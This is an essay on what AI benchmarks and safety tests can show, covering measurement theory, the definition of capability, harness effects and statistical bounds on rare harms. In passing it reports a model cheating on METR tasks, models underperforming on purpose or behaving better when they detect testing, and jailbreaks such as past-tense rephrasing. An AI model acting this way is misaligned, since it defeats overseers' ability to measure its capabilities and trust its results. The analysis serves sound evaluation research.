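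### Two theories of a test score

MIT researchers Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a conference paper, that even a plain accuracy figure relies on a theory of what the test measures. They argue that evaluators should state this theory openly, and they start with two theories that psychologists developed for people.

Classical test theory, from the early twentieth century, treats a score as the sum of two parts:

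φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is random error, which averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. A student may misread one question and guess another correctly, but over many equivalent versions of the test her average will approach her true score. Jo and Wilson argue that almost every AI benchmark relies on this theory, because evaluators average a model's marks over all the questions, counting each equally, and treat the result as the model's capability.

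Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, makes ability a hidden quantity that affects the chance of answering each question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 per cent. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 88 per cent on a question with a discrimination of 2, but only 62 per cent on a question with a discrimination of 0.5. Statisticians estimate a and b from the answers of many test-takers.

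Two models can have the same accuracy but different estimated abilities. For example, a test might have ten questions, all with a difficulty of 0, where five have a discrimination of 2 and the other five have a discrimination of 0.5. Under this theory, each correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination.

| | Sharp questions right | Blunt questions right | Accuracy | Weighted score | Estimated ability |
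|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 50% | 4 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 8.5 | +0.45 |
| Model B | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 50% | 1 × 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 | −0.45 |

The best estimate of a model's ability is the value of θ at which its expected weighted score equals its actual one. At θ = 0.45, the formula gives a 71 per cent chance of success on each sharp question and 56 per cent on each blunt one. The expected weighted score is then 10 × 0.71 + 2.5 × 0.56, or about 8.5, which is what Model A got. The same calculation for Model B gives an estimate of −0.45.

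The two models' estimates differ only because the questions differ in discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If the questions had differed only in difficulty, two models with the same number of correct answers on the same test would have got the same estimate.

Which figure is better depends on why a question is blunt. If its answer key has an error, strong models will be marked wrong as often as weak ones, and item response theory correctly gives the question less weight. But the blunt questions might be the ones about drug doses on a test that otherwise covers anatomy. A hospital that wants a model to check doses should then prefer Model B, whatever its estimated ability. An evaluator can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is correct.

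### What happens when somebody rewords the questions

Both theories treat a test-taker's mistakes as random once ability is taken into account. Jo and Wilson accept this as a fairly reasonable assumption about people, but they argue that it fails for AI systems. A model's success can change with the wording of a question, with the settings that control how it chooses its words, and with the text that comes before the question. They add these shifts to the classical equation:

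φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

Here s(x) is the effect of the wording, r(h) the effect of the settings and g(c) the effect of the context. These shifts don't cancel out when an evaluator repeats the test, because each repetition has the same wording, settings and context. If a model would succeed 70 per cent of the time across all the natural ways of asking a question, but the benchmark's wording lowers this by 10 points, then after a thousand runs the evaluator will have a precise estimate of 60 per cent. The same people usually write all the questions in a benchmark, in much the same style, so the shifts may not cancel out across questions either.

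To measure the effect of wording, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used eight tasks from two existing benchmarks. In one, the model has to say which of two words comes first alphabetically, and in another, which of two statements is sarcastic. They asked each question in 20 wordings, drawn from about 150 for each task, and shuffled any answer options. For comparison, they also asked each question 20 times in its original wording.

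Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by as much as 15 percentage points. On a rhyming task, the original wording understated one Llama model's performance and overstated that of two models from other families. On individual questions, a model's success rate typically moved 10 to 50 points from its own average as the wording changed. On a task about cause and intention, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one on the original wording but lost to it on average over the rewordings. Two Gemma models changed places in the same way. These swaps happened on a single task of only 146 questions, so they don't contradict the ImageNet results.

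Some of the variation may come from the scoring. Jo and Wilson extracted the answers with pattern-matching rules, which could miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. The models were also very small. When Jo and Wilson tried GPT-4.1 and its smaller version with five rewordings per question, scores shifted by at most about 8 points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. Newer models may be steadier. The experiment shows that wording can bias a score, but it is poor evidence of how large the bias is for today's strongest models.

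Jo and Wilson also had to choose what to count as the true score. They assume that the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking, which defines capability as average performance across those wordings. That is sensible for a model that answers the public's questions. A security tester who wants to know the most an attacker could get out of a model should instead define capability as performance with the best wording anyone might find.

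They then analysed the same answers under four theories. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, although item response theory separated them more clearly and needed fewer questions. The other two theories assign each question a set of skills and estimate how well the model has mastered each skill. Their estimates of social reasoning differed sharply. In the simpler theory, poor film recommendations could only mean poor social reasoning. The other theory included a further skill, knowledge of the world, which accounted for many of the same mistakes, so the models' social reasoning scores came out much higher. More answers to the same questions wouldn't show which theory is right, but new questions might, if some needed social reasoning and hardly any knowledge of the world.

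Many evaluators don't yet deal with random error, which is the easier problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. On a test of 146 questions, a model that scores 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points in either direction, so a rival's lead of 3 or 4 points may well be luck. A statistical test would reveal this, but not whether the questions measure the wrong thing.

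### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, uses a measure that avoids some of these difficulties. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. The curve is much the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty. The unit therefore means something outside the test, provided tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

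In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours, and more than 270 hours. The estimate depends on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest is about a day and a half of a person's work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks at 40 hours a week. METR does not consider any of the three robust.

An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out, and each choice measures something slightly different. Counting it as a failure measures how often the model did the task as intended. But this may understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have succeeded without it. Counting it as a success measures the ability to get a passing mark by any means. Leaving it out distorts the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do.

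Running GPT-5.6 Sol more often on the same tasks would reduce the random error in each of the three figures, but the figures would still be far apart. METR could bring them closer together by removing the opportunities to cheat and running the model again. METR would know to do this only because somebody had already decided that a run can pass the scoring rule without being a real success.

### When the benchmark becomes the definition

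Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that the construct a benchmark is meant to measure can change. Researchers treat a good benchmark score as evidence of a capability, so developers build systems that score well. As these systems come to dominate the field, people start to understand the capability as whatever the systems do, and eventually the benchmark no longer measures anything independent of itself.

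The process Kalaitzidis describes goes further than Goodhart's law, which warns that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Under Goodhart's law the original goal stays the same, so somebody who remembers it can see that the measure no longer matches it. In Kalaitzidis's process the goal changes too, which makes the mismatch much harder to notice. Researchers who reach a limit will blame a lack of data or training, because their benchmarks can't show that the whole approach is at fault.

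As a remedy he proposes that researchers say what a capability would require before they build a test for it. They should state the claim, identify the theory behind it, work out what a system would need on that theory, and then check whether the test can tell a system with the right mechanism from one that succeeds by other means. He applies this to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux and colleagues for machines that learn by themselves. The proposal criticises current AI for learning almost nothing once it is in use, but according to Kalaitzidis its tests would still pass a system that doesn't learn in the way the proposal demands.

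His argument is strongest for words like "reasoning", which people often use to mean a certain way of reaching an answer. It is much weaker for a claim such as "this model can take over a poorly defended network", because the network's owner has no reason to care whether the attacker used the right mechanism. An audit of one proposal also can't show how common the trap is, and some of the history suggests that people don't always fall into it. As Nguyen notes, people's idea of intelligence has shifted as machines succeeded at tasks that were once too hard for them. If benchmarks had simply become the definition of intelligence, those successes would have settled whether machines are intelligent.

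Kalaitzidis says people should reject his framework if ordinary benchmarks predict how systems behave in really new conditions as accurately as tests designed his way do. Whether they do is an empirical question, and a good one for evaluators to study.

### Do better tests cure bad tests?

Defenders of evaluation can reply that these problems are a reason to build better tests, and they are right about much of this. Evaluators can reword their questions and average the results, keep the questions secret, report margins of error, and close the loopholes that let a model cheat. They can replace a count of refusals with conversations graded by clinicians. Researchers also found the faults largely by testing. Recht's team built another test set to find out how far ImageNet scores carry over, and Jo and Wilson measured the effect of wording by asking the questions again.

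A defender could go further and do without constructs. On this view, which Jo and Wilson discuss, a benchmark only has to predict outcomes that people care about, such as failures in use or customer satisfaction. The pilots' aptitude test works the same way, and the approach works well where people agree on the outcome and have plenty of records to check against. A company that wants fewer complaints can check whether models with higher scores get fewer. Jo and Wilson accept that benchmarks should ultimately be judged by such outcomes. But if the next model scores higher and gets more complaints, the company will need some idea of what the test measured to find out why.

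Some people hope for a theory-free science, which would consist of data and predictions without any human preconceptions. Mel Andrews examines this ideal in *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025). Freiesleben and Zezulka reject the idea that benchmarks can achieve it, because people need theory to say what a score is evidence for. Benchmarks can look theory-free because anyone can enter a model and the highest score wins.

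Judging one test better than another already depends on some theory. Anthropic could call graded conversations a better test than a refusal count only because it already believed that abandoning somebody in crisis is a failure, and it couldn't have learned that from counting refusals. Hardly anyone would dispute that belief, so relying on it does little to weaken the conclusion. People disagree much more about what counts as reasoning or understanding. Experiments can narrow that disagreement. If a model stops succeeding when somebody changes an irrelevant name, for example, most people would accept that as evidence against reasoning. But experiments can't settle the question for people who mean different things by "reasoning".

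Narrowing a claim is often easier than building a better test. Freiesleben and Zezulka advise researchers to do this when the evidence for a claim's assumptions is weak. For example, a developer can report that a model solved more of 250 logic problems than its rival, in 20 wordings and with the same tools, rather than announce that it reasons better. Someone choosing a model for similar problems may not need to know more.

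## Can a test show that a system lacks a capability?

The narrow claims that tests support best are usually positive, such as that a model solved certain problems. But safety often depends on negative claims, such as that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, or that it cannot break into a well-defended network. A test only shows what a model did, and a model that failed a task may still be capable of it.

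The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability, which requires that nothing prevent her from serving now. Claims about what an AI model can do are usually about general abilities. A model that fails because the test software cut off its answer still has the general ability, like the player without a racquet.

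### What "can" means for a model

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from a definition that they think most AI researchers already use without stating it. On this definition, a model can do a task if it does so reliably in some conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the tools, and the method for choosing words from the model's probabilities. A capable model can therefore fail in bad conditions. A program that picks every word at random does not count as capable, because it never produces correct answers reliably, though it will occasionally produce one.

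Harding and Sharadin object that a model can succeed reliably for the wrong reason. They imagine a man who separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised which of these vases are forgeries, or he may be sorting worn vases from well-kept ones, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, he hasn't shown that he can detect forgeries.

They therefore add a requirement. Roughly, a model has the capability to do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of conditions in which, across many examples of the task, the model reliably succeeds at X when aiming at X best explains its output. Evaluation researchers have begun to use the short version, for instance in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

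In Harding and Sharadin's sense, a model is "trying" to add if addition explains its output better than any rival activity does. This doesn't require a will or a desire, and they don't assume that models are agents. An evaluator can test whether a model is trying to add by changing the question and seeing how the answer changes. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the word "plus" replaces the + sign. Now suppose the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. The model still gives the correct sum for 23 + 34, but it will also answer "57" to 24 + 34, so following the instruction explains its output better than addition does.

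Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this test has limits. In translation, almost any change to the sentence alters the correct answer, so evaluators have few irrelevant changes to try. The test also can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour in all conditions, as "it understands the text" and "it tracks word statistics extremely well" might. To decide between them, evaluators may have to look at the model's internal computations.

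### Failures without an attempt

On this definition, many failures are not evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model that refuses to write malware, for example, has not tried to write it. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often but mostly leaves its chance of success unchanged when it does attempt them. Bengio and colleagues report that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around this training.

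A wrong answer can be much better evidence that a system lacks a capability than a refusal is. Suppose a model must multiply two eight-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Its answers are nearly always wrong, but they have about the right length, change when the digits change, and stay the same when somebody rewords the question. This looks like failed multiplication rather than some other activity, so it is good evidence that the model can't multiply such numbers under those conditions. It might still succeed if it could write out the steps.

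An evaluator could abuse the definition by excusing every failure as a lack of trying. The definition could also mislead an honest evaluator. Bengio and colleagues note that models' accuracy on mathematics problems can drop significantly when the problems include irrelevant information. By Harding and Sharadin's test, a model whose answer changes for an irrelevant reason wasn't trying, although it seems more natural to say it tried and got confused. If the evaluator discards those answers, the model will look better than it is. Harding and Sharadin reduce this danger by having evaluators choose the test for trying in advance, and by placing less trust in a result when the model tried on only a narrow range of questions.

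### Standard objections

Philosophers have defined human abilities in terms of trying since the early twentieth century, and they have found two kinds of counterexample. In one kind, a person has the ability but doesn't meet the definition. For example, a good golfer can hole a short putt but will sometimes try and miss. A definition that requires only reliable success when trying would include her, but it would still exclude someone who dances well except when she tries to, because trying makes her nervous and she flails.

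In other counterexamples, the definition implies that a person has an ability they seem to lack. Suppose a man's phobia is so severe that he can't even try to pick up a spider. He would succeed if he tried, so by the definition he can pick it up. Harding and Sharadin face the same problem with a hypothetical model whose safety training is so good that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. Perhaps the model would succeed if it tried, but the training seems to have removed the ability.

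They suggest borrowing a revised definition from the literature on human ability: someone can do X if there is some action available to her that would lead her to do X if she tried it. The nervous dancer might dance by trying to follow her partner. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. Philosophers still dispute whether this revision works. Another view treats abilities as dispositions to succeed when trying, much as fragility is a glass's disposition to break. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that this view shares some of the older definition's problems.

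The case of perfect safety training probably matters less to evaluators than to philosophers, because a developer can't know that the training was perfect without first establishing that no prompt gets around it. Negative claims of this kind are hard to establish.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

The difficulty comes from the words "some set of conditions" in the definition. Let B stand for a set of conditions, and let R(B) mean that in those conditions the model reliably succeeds at the task when it tries. Then:

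- The model can do the task: ∃B R(B), or "there is at least one B for which R(B) is true".
- The model cannot do the task: ∀B ¬R(B), or "for every B, R(B) is false".

An evaluator can show that a model has a capability by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds. If the model fails under a hundred sets of conditions, that shows it lacks the capability only if there are no other conditions to try.

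A test can sometimes show that a system lacks a capability. Some companies let customers choose only from a fixed menu of questions. If the menu has forty questions, and the software always gives the same reply to the same question, the company can run all forty. If no reply contains medical advice, this proves that customers can't get it from the system. Once customers can type whatever they like, there are far too many possible inputs to check.

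Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. Mahran (2026), in the preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a formal argument that behavioural tests can establish at most a lower bound. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that testers find is also typically only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do.

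Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that evaluations don't provide strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. This seems too strong. How much a failure tells us depends on how likely a capable model would have been to pass the same test. One failed prompt is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if several skilled teams spend months on different approaches, with good tools and extra training, and the model fails at even easy versions of the task. Evaluators can also try their methods on another model known to have the capability. If the methods reveal it in that model, failing to find it in the new one is stronger evidence that it is absent.

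Barnett and Thiergart note that a model may have some competence at several component skills of a dangerous capability. Such a model may need only a better prompt or harness to combine them, so an evaluator who sees this partial success should be slower to conclude that the capability is absent.

Physicists accept that no signal travels faster than light, partly because nobody has observed one that does and partly because a very well-tested theory implies it. Evaluators have no comparable theory of what a large language model cannot do, so they must rely more on failed attempts to find a capability. Still, they shouldn't treat every gap in testing as a hidden danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such gaps create uncertainty without proving that a dangerous capability exists.

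### Successes that show less than they seem to

Positive results need checking too, because a model can get the right answer by luck, from memory or through a shortcut. Someone who rolls a six was in one sense able to roll it, but she had no control over the result and can't be expected to do it again.

Harding and Sharadin give two real examples. BERT, an early Google language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In a 2019 experiment, researchers found that three simple rules largely explained its success, one of which was to answer yes when the two sentences shared enough words. When the researchers wrote sentence pairs for which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did worse. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known collection of problems about which of two quantities causes the other, so its correct answers there were little evidence of whether it could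 reason about causes.

Shortcuts like these undermine claims about reasoning, but they matter much less for a claim that a model can break into networks, as long as they work on real networks. Reliability also matters less for some harms. One success in a hundred attempts may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying, though a medical system with that success rate would be useless.

These complications weaken the asymmetry but don't remove it. An evaluator who doubts a success can repeat the task, change the details, read the transcript and look for leaked answers, and after a manageable number of these checks, little doubt remains. If the evaluator doubts a failure, though, there is always another method to try.

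### The model or the model with its harness?

A harness can greatly affect what a model appears able to do. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for the same model in two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before acting.

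| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's own context management, which carries the model's private reasoning over from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the adapter. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra did much better in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

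OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed a large gap in the same direction.

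Sol's lower score reflected its memory settings as well as the model's ability, so it didn't show that Sol couldn't learn these games. Much of Astra's score seems to have come from the model rather than the new harness. If the harness were responsible, a weaker model should do about as well in it, but Sol scored only 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings, far below Astra's score in the adapter. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games and the harnesses may have differed in detail.

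Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, the numbers set by training, and treat everything else, including the harness, as test conditions. On that view, Astra had the capability with both harnesses, but the standard one kept it from fully showing. They call this way of drawing the line largely conventional, and they would treat a very complex harness as part of a new model. One could also say that Astra with the adapter and Astra with the standard harness are different systems, and that only the first can play the games almost perfectly.

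A claim that a configured system can't do something covers only that configuration, so it is much easier to support than a claim that the bare model can't, which covers every harness anyone might build. Suppose a developer puts a perfect filter on its chatbot, so that no instructions for making a weapon reach a user. Harding and Sharadin would say that the filtered system lacks the ability to provide such instructions, while the model inside keeps it. Testing the filtered system is the right way to judge what customers can get from the chatbot, but it doesn't show what a thief could do with a copy of the model.

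Comparisons between models also depend on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9 per cent circulated alongside a score of 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. In the standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize favours comparing models in the standard harness because the conditions are the same for every developer's model. Harding and Sharadin would instead test each model under the conditions that suit it best, since identical conditions can handicap one model more than another. Each method suits its purpose, but only Harding and Sharadin's is designed to find out what each model can do.

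*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a capability claim leaves out how testers elicited the capability, it is a claim about a test configuration. It cites a METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, changes in elicitation made a much bigger difference than changes of model version.

### How evaluators look for a model's best performance

Evaluators can improve a model's performance in many ways. They can put worked examples in the prompt, which help the model attempt the intended task instead of a different one. They can have it write out its reasoning, which makes it more likely to succeed at the task it attempts. They can also switch off its safeguards and give it tools, a better harness, more text to work with and more attempts.

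Evaluators can also train the model further on the task. Strictly speaking, this produces a different model, and its success doesn't prove that the original had the capability. But Harding and Sharadin point out that if very little training is enough, the original probably had the capability already. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the capability is to elicit.

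None of this shows evaluators when to stop testing. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators are getting the best out of a model. If its score is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was in the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos Preview, the evaluators know they haven't found the limit. If the score levels off, they have some evidence of a limit for the methods they used, but not for other methods. Sol's score, for example, would probably have levelled off in the old harness too. And if a model deliberately underperforms, more of the usual effort may not help at all.

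Developers don't find every flaw before release. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a competition that turned up more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. The paper also lists more reliable elicitation, and methods for inferring rare or suppressed capabilities, among unsolved research problems. Bengio and colleagues write that performance depends heavily on the examples and prompts in a test, so it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task.

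Their own report, from February 2026, lists things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving mathematics problems that require novel insight. In July, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. Sol is newer than the models the experts knew, so this doesn't prove they were wrong about those models. But it shows that "AI cannot do this" may hold only for the models available at the time, and people should read it that way.

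For misuse, a more modest claim is often enough. Barnett and Thiergart observe that the only capabilities that matter for misuse are those that people can elicit. A developer could therefore claim that a team with a stated level of skill, budget and time failed to get a model to do something, which tests can support well. To conclude that the model is safe from misuse, the developer must also assume that attackers won't be more skilled or patient than the team, or find better methods later. This is a fairly strong assumption for a model that anyone can download and keep forever. Barnett and Thiergart worry more about a misaligned system acting on its own, because it might use capabilities that the evaluators never found.

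### If capabilities are real, what does a failure mean?

Evaluators also disagree about what a capability is, and this affects what they can learn from a system's failure on a test. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) defends a broadly realist view, in which capabilities are hidden factors in a system that cause differences in its scores. The opposing, deflationary view is that talk of capabilities only summarises scores. Operationalists hold the strictest form of this view.

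Burden illustrates the difference between performance and capability with mazes. An evaluator interested only in performance reports the percentage of mazes a system solved, which will fall if harder ones are added. An evaluator interested in capability might report the largest maze the system can reliably solve, which should stay the same. Suppose a system solves nearly every maze up to 20 squares wide and almost none above 25. A realist will look for a cause, such as how much of the route the system can keep track of, and predict that it also fails at other tasks that need the same memory. If these predictions succeed, the evaluator has an explanation for the negative finding as well as a list of failures. The explanation also suggests how the system might overcome the limit, for instance with a notepad. Burden warns that naming a hidden factor doesn't make it real, and he puts particular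 weight on whether it predicts future results.

For the deflationist, "the model can't solve mazes 30 squares wide" means that it scored badly on them, which is easy to establish. But a regulator who asks whether a model can help make a weapon also wants to know whether it could do so with methods that nobody has tried yet. If the deflationist includes the scores that the model *would* get with those methods, the negative claim again covers all conditions and is as hard to prove as the realist's.

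The realist has one advantage, because if something in the model causes its successes, evidence that the cause is missing can support a negative claim without any failed tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives an example it calls trivial, in which one can conclude from GPT-2's architecture and training data that it cannot process audio input. Bengio and colleagues describe a less trivial one, in which developers filter information about biological threats out of the training data so that a model never develops the dangerous knowledge. These arguments apply most directly to the model on its own. A program that transcribes speech would let GPT-2 respond to a recording, and a harness with web search might supply some of the information that the developers filtered out.

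## How much does a clean safety test say about rare harms?

For many harms, a developer only has to show that a model produces harmful outputs very rarely, not that it cannot produce them. Testers can try to establish this by sending the model a large number of prompts and counting the harmful outputs. If they find none, they report a clean result.

If each prompt has the same unknown chance p of producing a harmful output, and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean result on n prompts is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean result on n prompts therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n on the rate of harmful outputs. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this result, known as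 the rule of three, in a medical journal in 1983.

After 100,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 100,000. Over a billion uses, that allows up to 30,000 harmful outputs. The true number may be far smaller, or zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically evaluate models on hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas models in use process billions a day.

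The bound also covers only the harmful outputs that testers would notice. If the program that judges the outputs misses half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles, and a billion uses could produce as many as 60,000 harmful outputs.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

A regulator who already suspects that a model is unsafe may want to know how much a clean result should change her mind. Kaur (2026) calculates this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper is a single-author preprint from a security company, APIsec, but its mathematics is simple, as Kaur acknowledges, and readers can check it with a calculator.

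Kaur compares two hypotheses. On the worse one, the model produces harmful outputs at a rate p_u, which is too high. On the better one, it produces them at a lower, acceptable rate p_s. A clean result on n prompts has probability (1 − p_u)^n on the first hypothesis and (1 − p_s)^n on the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

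The regulator multiplies her odds on the worse hypothesis by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 practically rules out the worse hypothesis.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a harm rate of 0.001 is unacceptable and a rate of 0.0005 is acceptable. A model with the unacceptable rate has a 59 per cent chance of a clean result, and a model with the acceptable rate has a 77 per cent chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence about which rate is the true one, since a regulator who thought the two equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the unacceptable rate only from 50 to 44 per cent.

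The same test is much more informative about common harms. If the unacceptable rate is 1 per cent and the acceptable rate is 0.5 per cent, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. A model with a 1 per cent harm rate would produce between four and five harmful outputs in 458 prompts on average, so seeing none would be surprising. The table gives Kaur's figures for rarer harms, comparing each rate with half that rate.

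| Clean prompts needed to cut the odds | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| A hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur states the pattern as two theorems. Suppose testers can afford at most N independent trials and want a clean result to bring the likelihood ratio down to τ or below. Let r be the acceptable harm rate divided by the unacceptable one. The boundary is then approximately:

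p_min = ln(1/τ) / [N(1 − r)]

Some feasible number of clean trials is enough if the unacceptable rate is above this boundary (the first theorem), but no feasible number is enough if it is below (the second). The boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000 if at most 100,000 trials are feasible, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, and the aim is only to halve the odds that the system has the unacceptable rate.

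The second theorem rules out less as the number of trials grows, though Kaur calls it an impossibility result. A developer who can run a million trials lowers the boundary to 1.4 in a million. Testers can also count borderline outputs as harmful, which raises the rate they are trying to detect. They then need a reason to think that a model with few borderline outputs produces even fewer severe ones.

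The regulator must also choose τ, and testing can't determine it. In Kaur's formula, τ depends on the odds she starts with and on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If she starts with even odds and considers the unsafe release a hundred times worse, she needs a τ of 0.01, the value in the bottom row of the table.

### Clean results and single failures

Kaur also finds that in a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the harm rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000, and weaker below that rate. At 1 in 1,000, for example, a single failure multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.3.

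If the unacceptable rate is 1 per cent, a clean result and a single failure in 520 prompts both favour the safer hypothesis. The worse model would produce 5.2 harmful outputs on average and the better one 2.6, so a single failure fits the better model more closely. It cuts the odds of the worse hypothesis about sevenfold, and a clean result cuts them about fourteenfold. The clean result therefore carries about 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale, but this doesn't show that it can outweigh an alarming failure, because a single failure at this rate is evidence of safety. The unacceptable rate must lie between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000 for a single failure to count against the model and still be weaker evidence than a clean result.

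All of this concerns how often the harm occurs. One reproducible failure is still better evidence of whether the model can produce the harm at all than a clean benchmark is.

### Eight test suites

Kaur audited eight evaluation suites to see what existing tests can support. Kaur used the number of prompts in each suite to calculate what a test of that size could show at an assumed harm rate, without running the suites. The results therefore don't rank the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things; XSTest, for instance, measures how often a model refuses safe requests.

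The eight prompt sets in the audit range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. If a model responds harmfully to 1 per cent of prompts, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no failures below 5 per cent, and seven of the eight sets are that large. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a test needs nearly 3,000 prompts, more than any of the sets has. A model with that lower rate would pass AdvBench without a single failure 59 per cent of the time.

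Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. If two models have harm rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, the suites have a 15 to 59 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance.

These figures probably overstate what a clean test shows, because the prompts in a suite aren't fully independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one tends to refuse the others. With 25 prompts to a template and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

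Published results often leave out the information readers need to correct for this. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often users would get a harmful response.

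Test prompts may also differ from what people actually send. Kaur compared two of the suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is unsurprising for collections of harmful requests, and Kaur acknowledges that the prompts may still resemble what attackers send. But unless testers have reason to think their prompts represent real use, a clean result does not put an upper limit on the rate of harm in real use, no matter how many prompts they test. A clean result is even weaker evidence of safety if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

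### One good attack can be worth thousands of prompts

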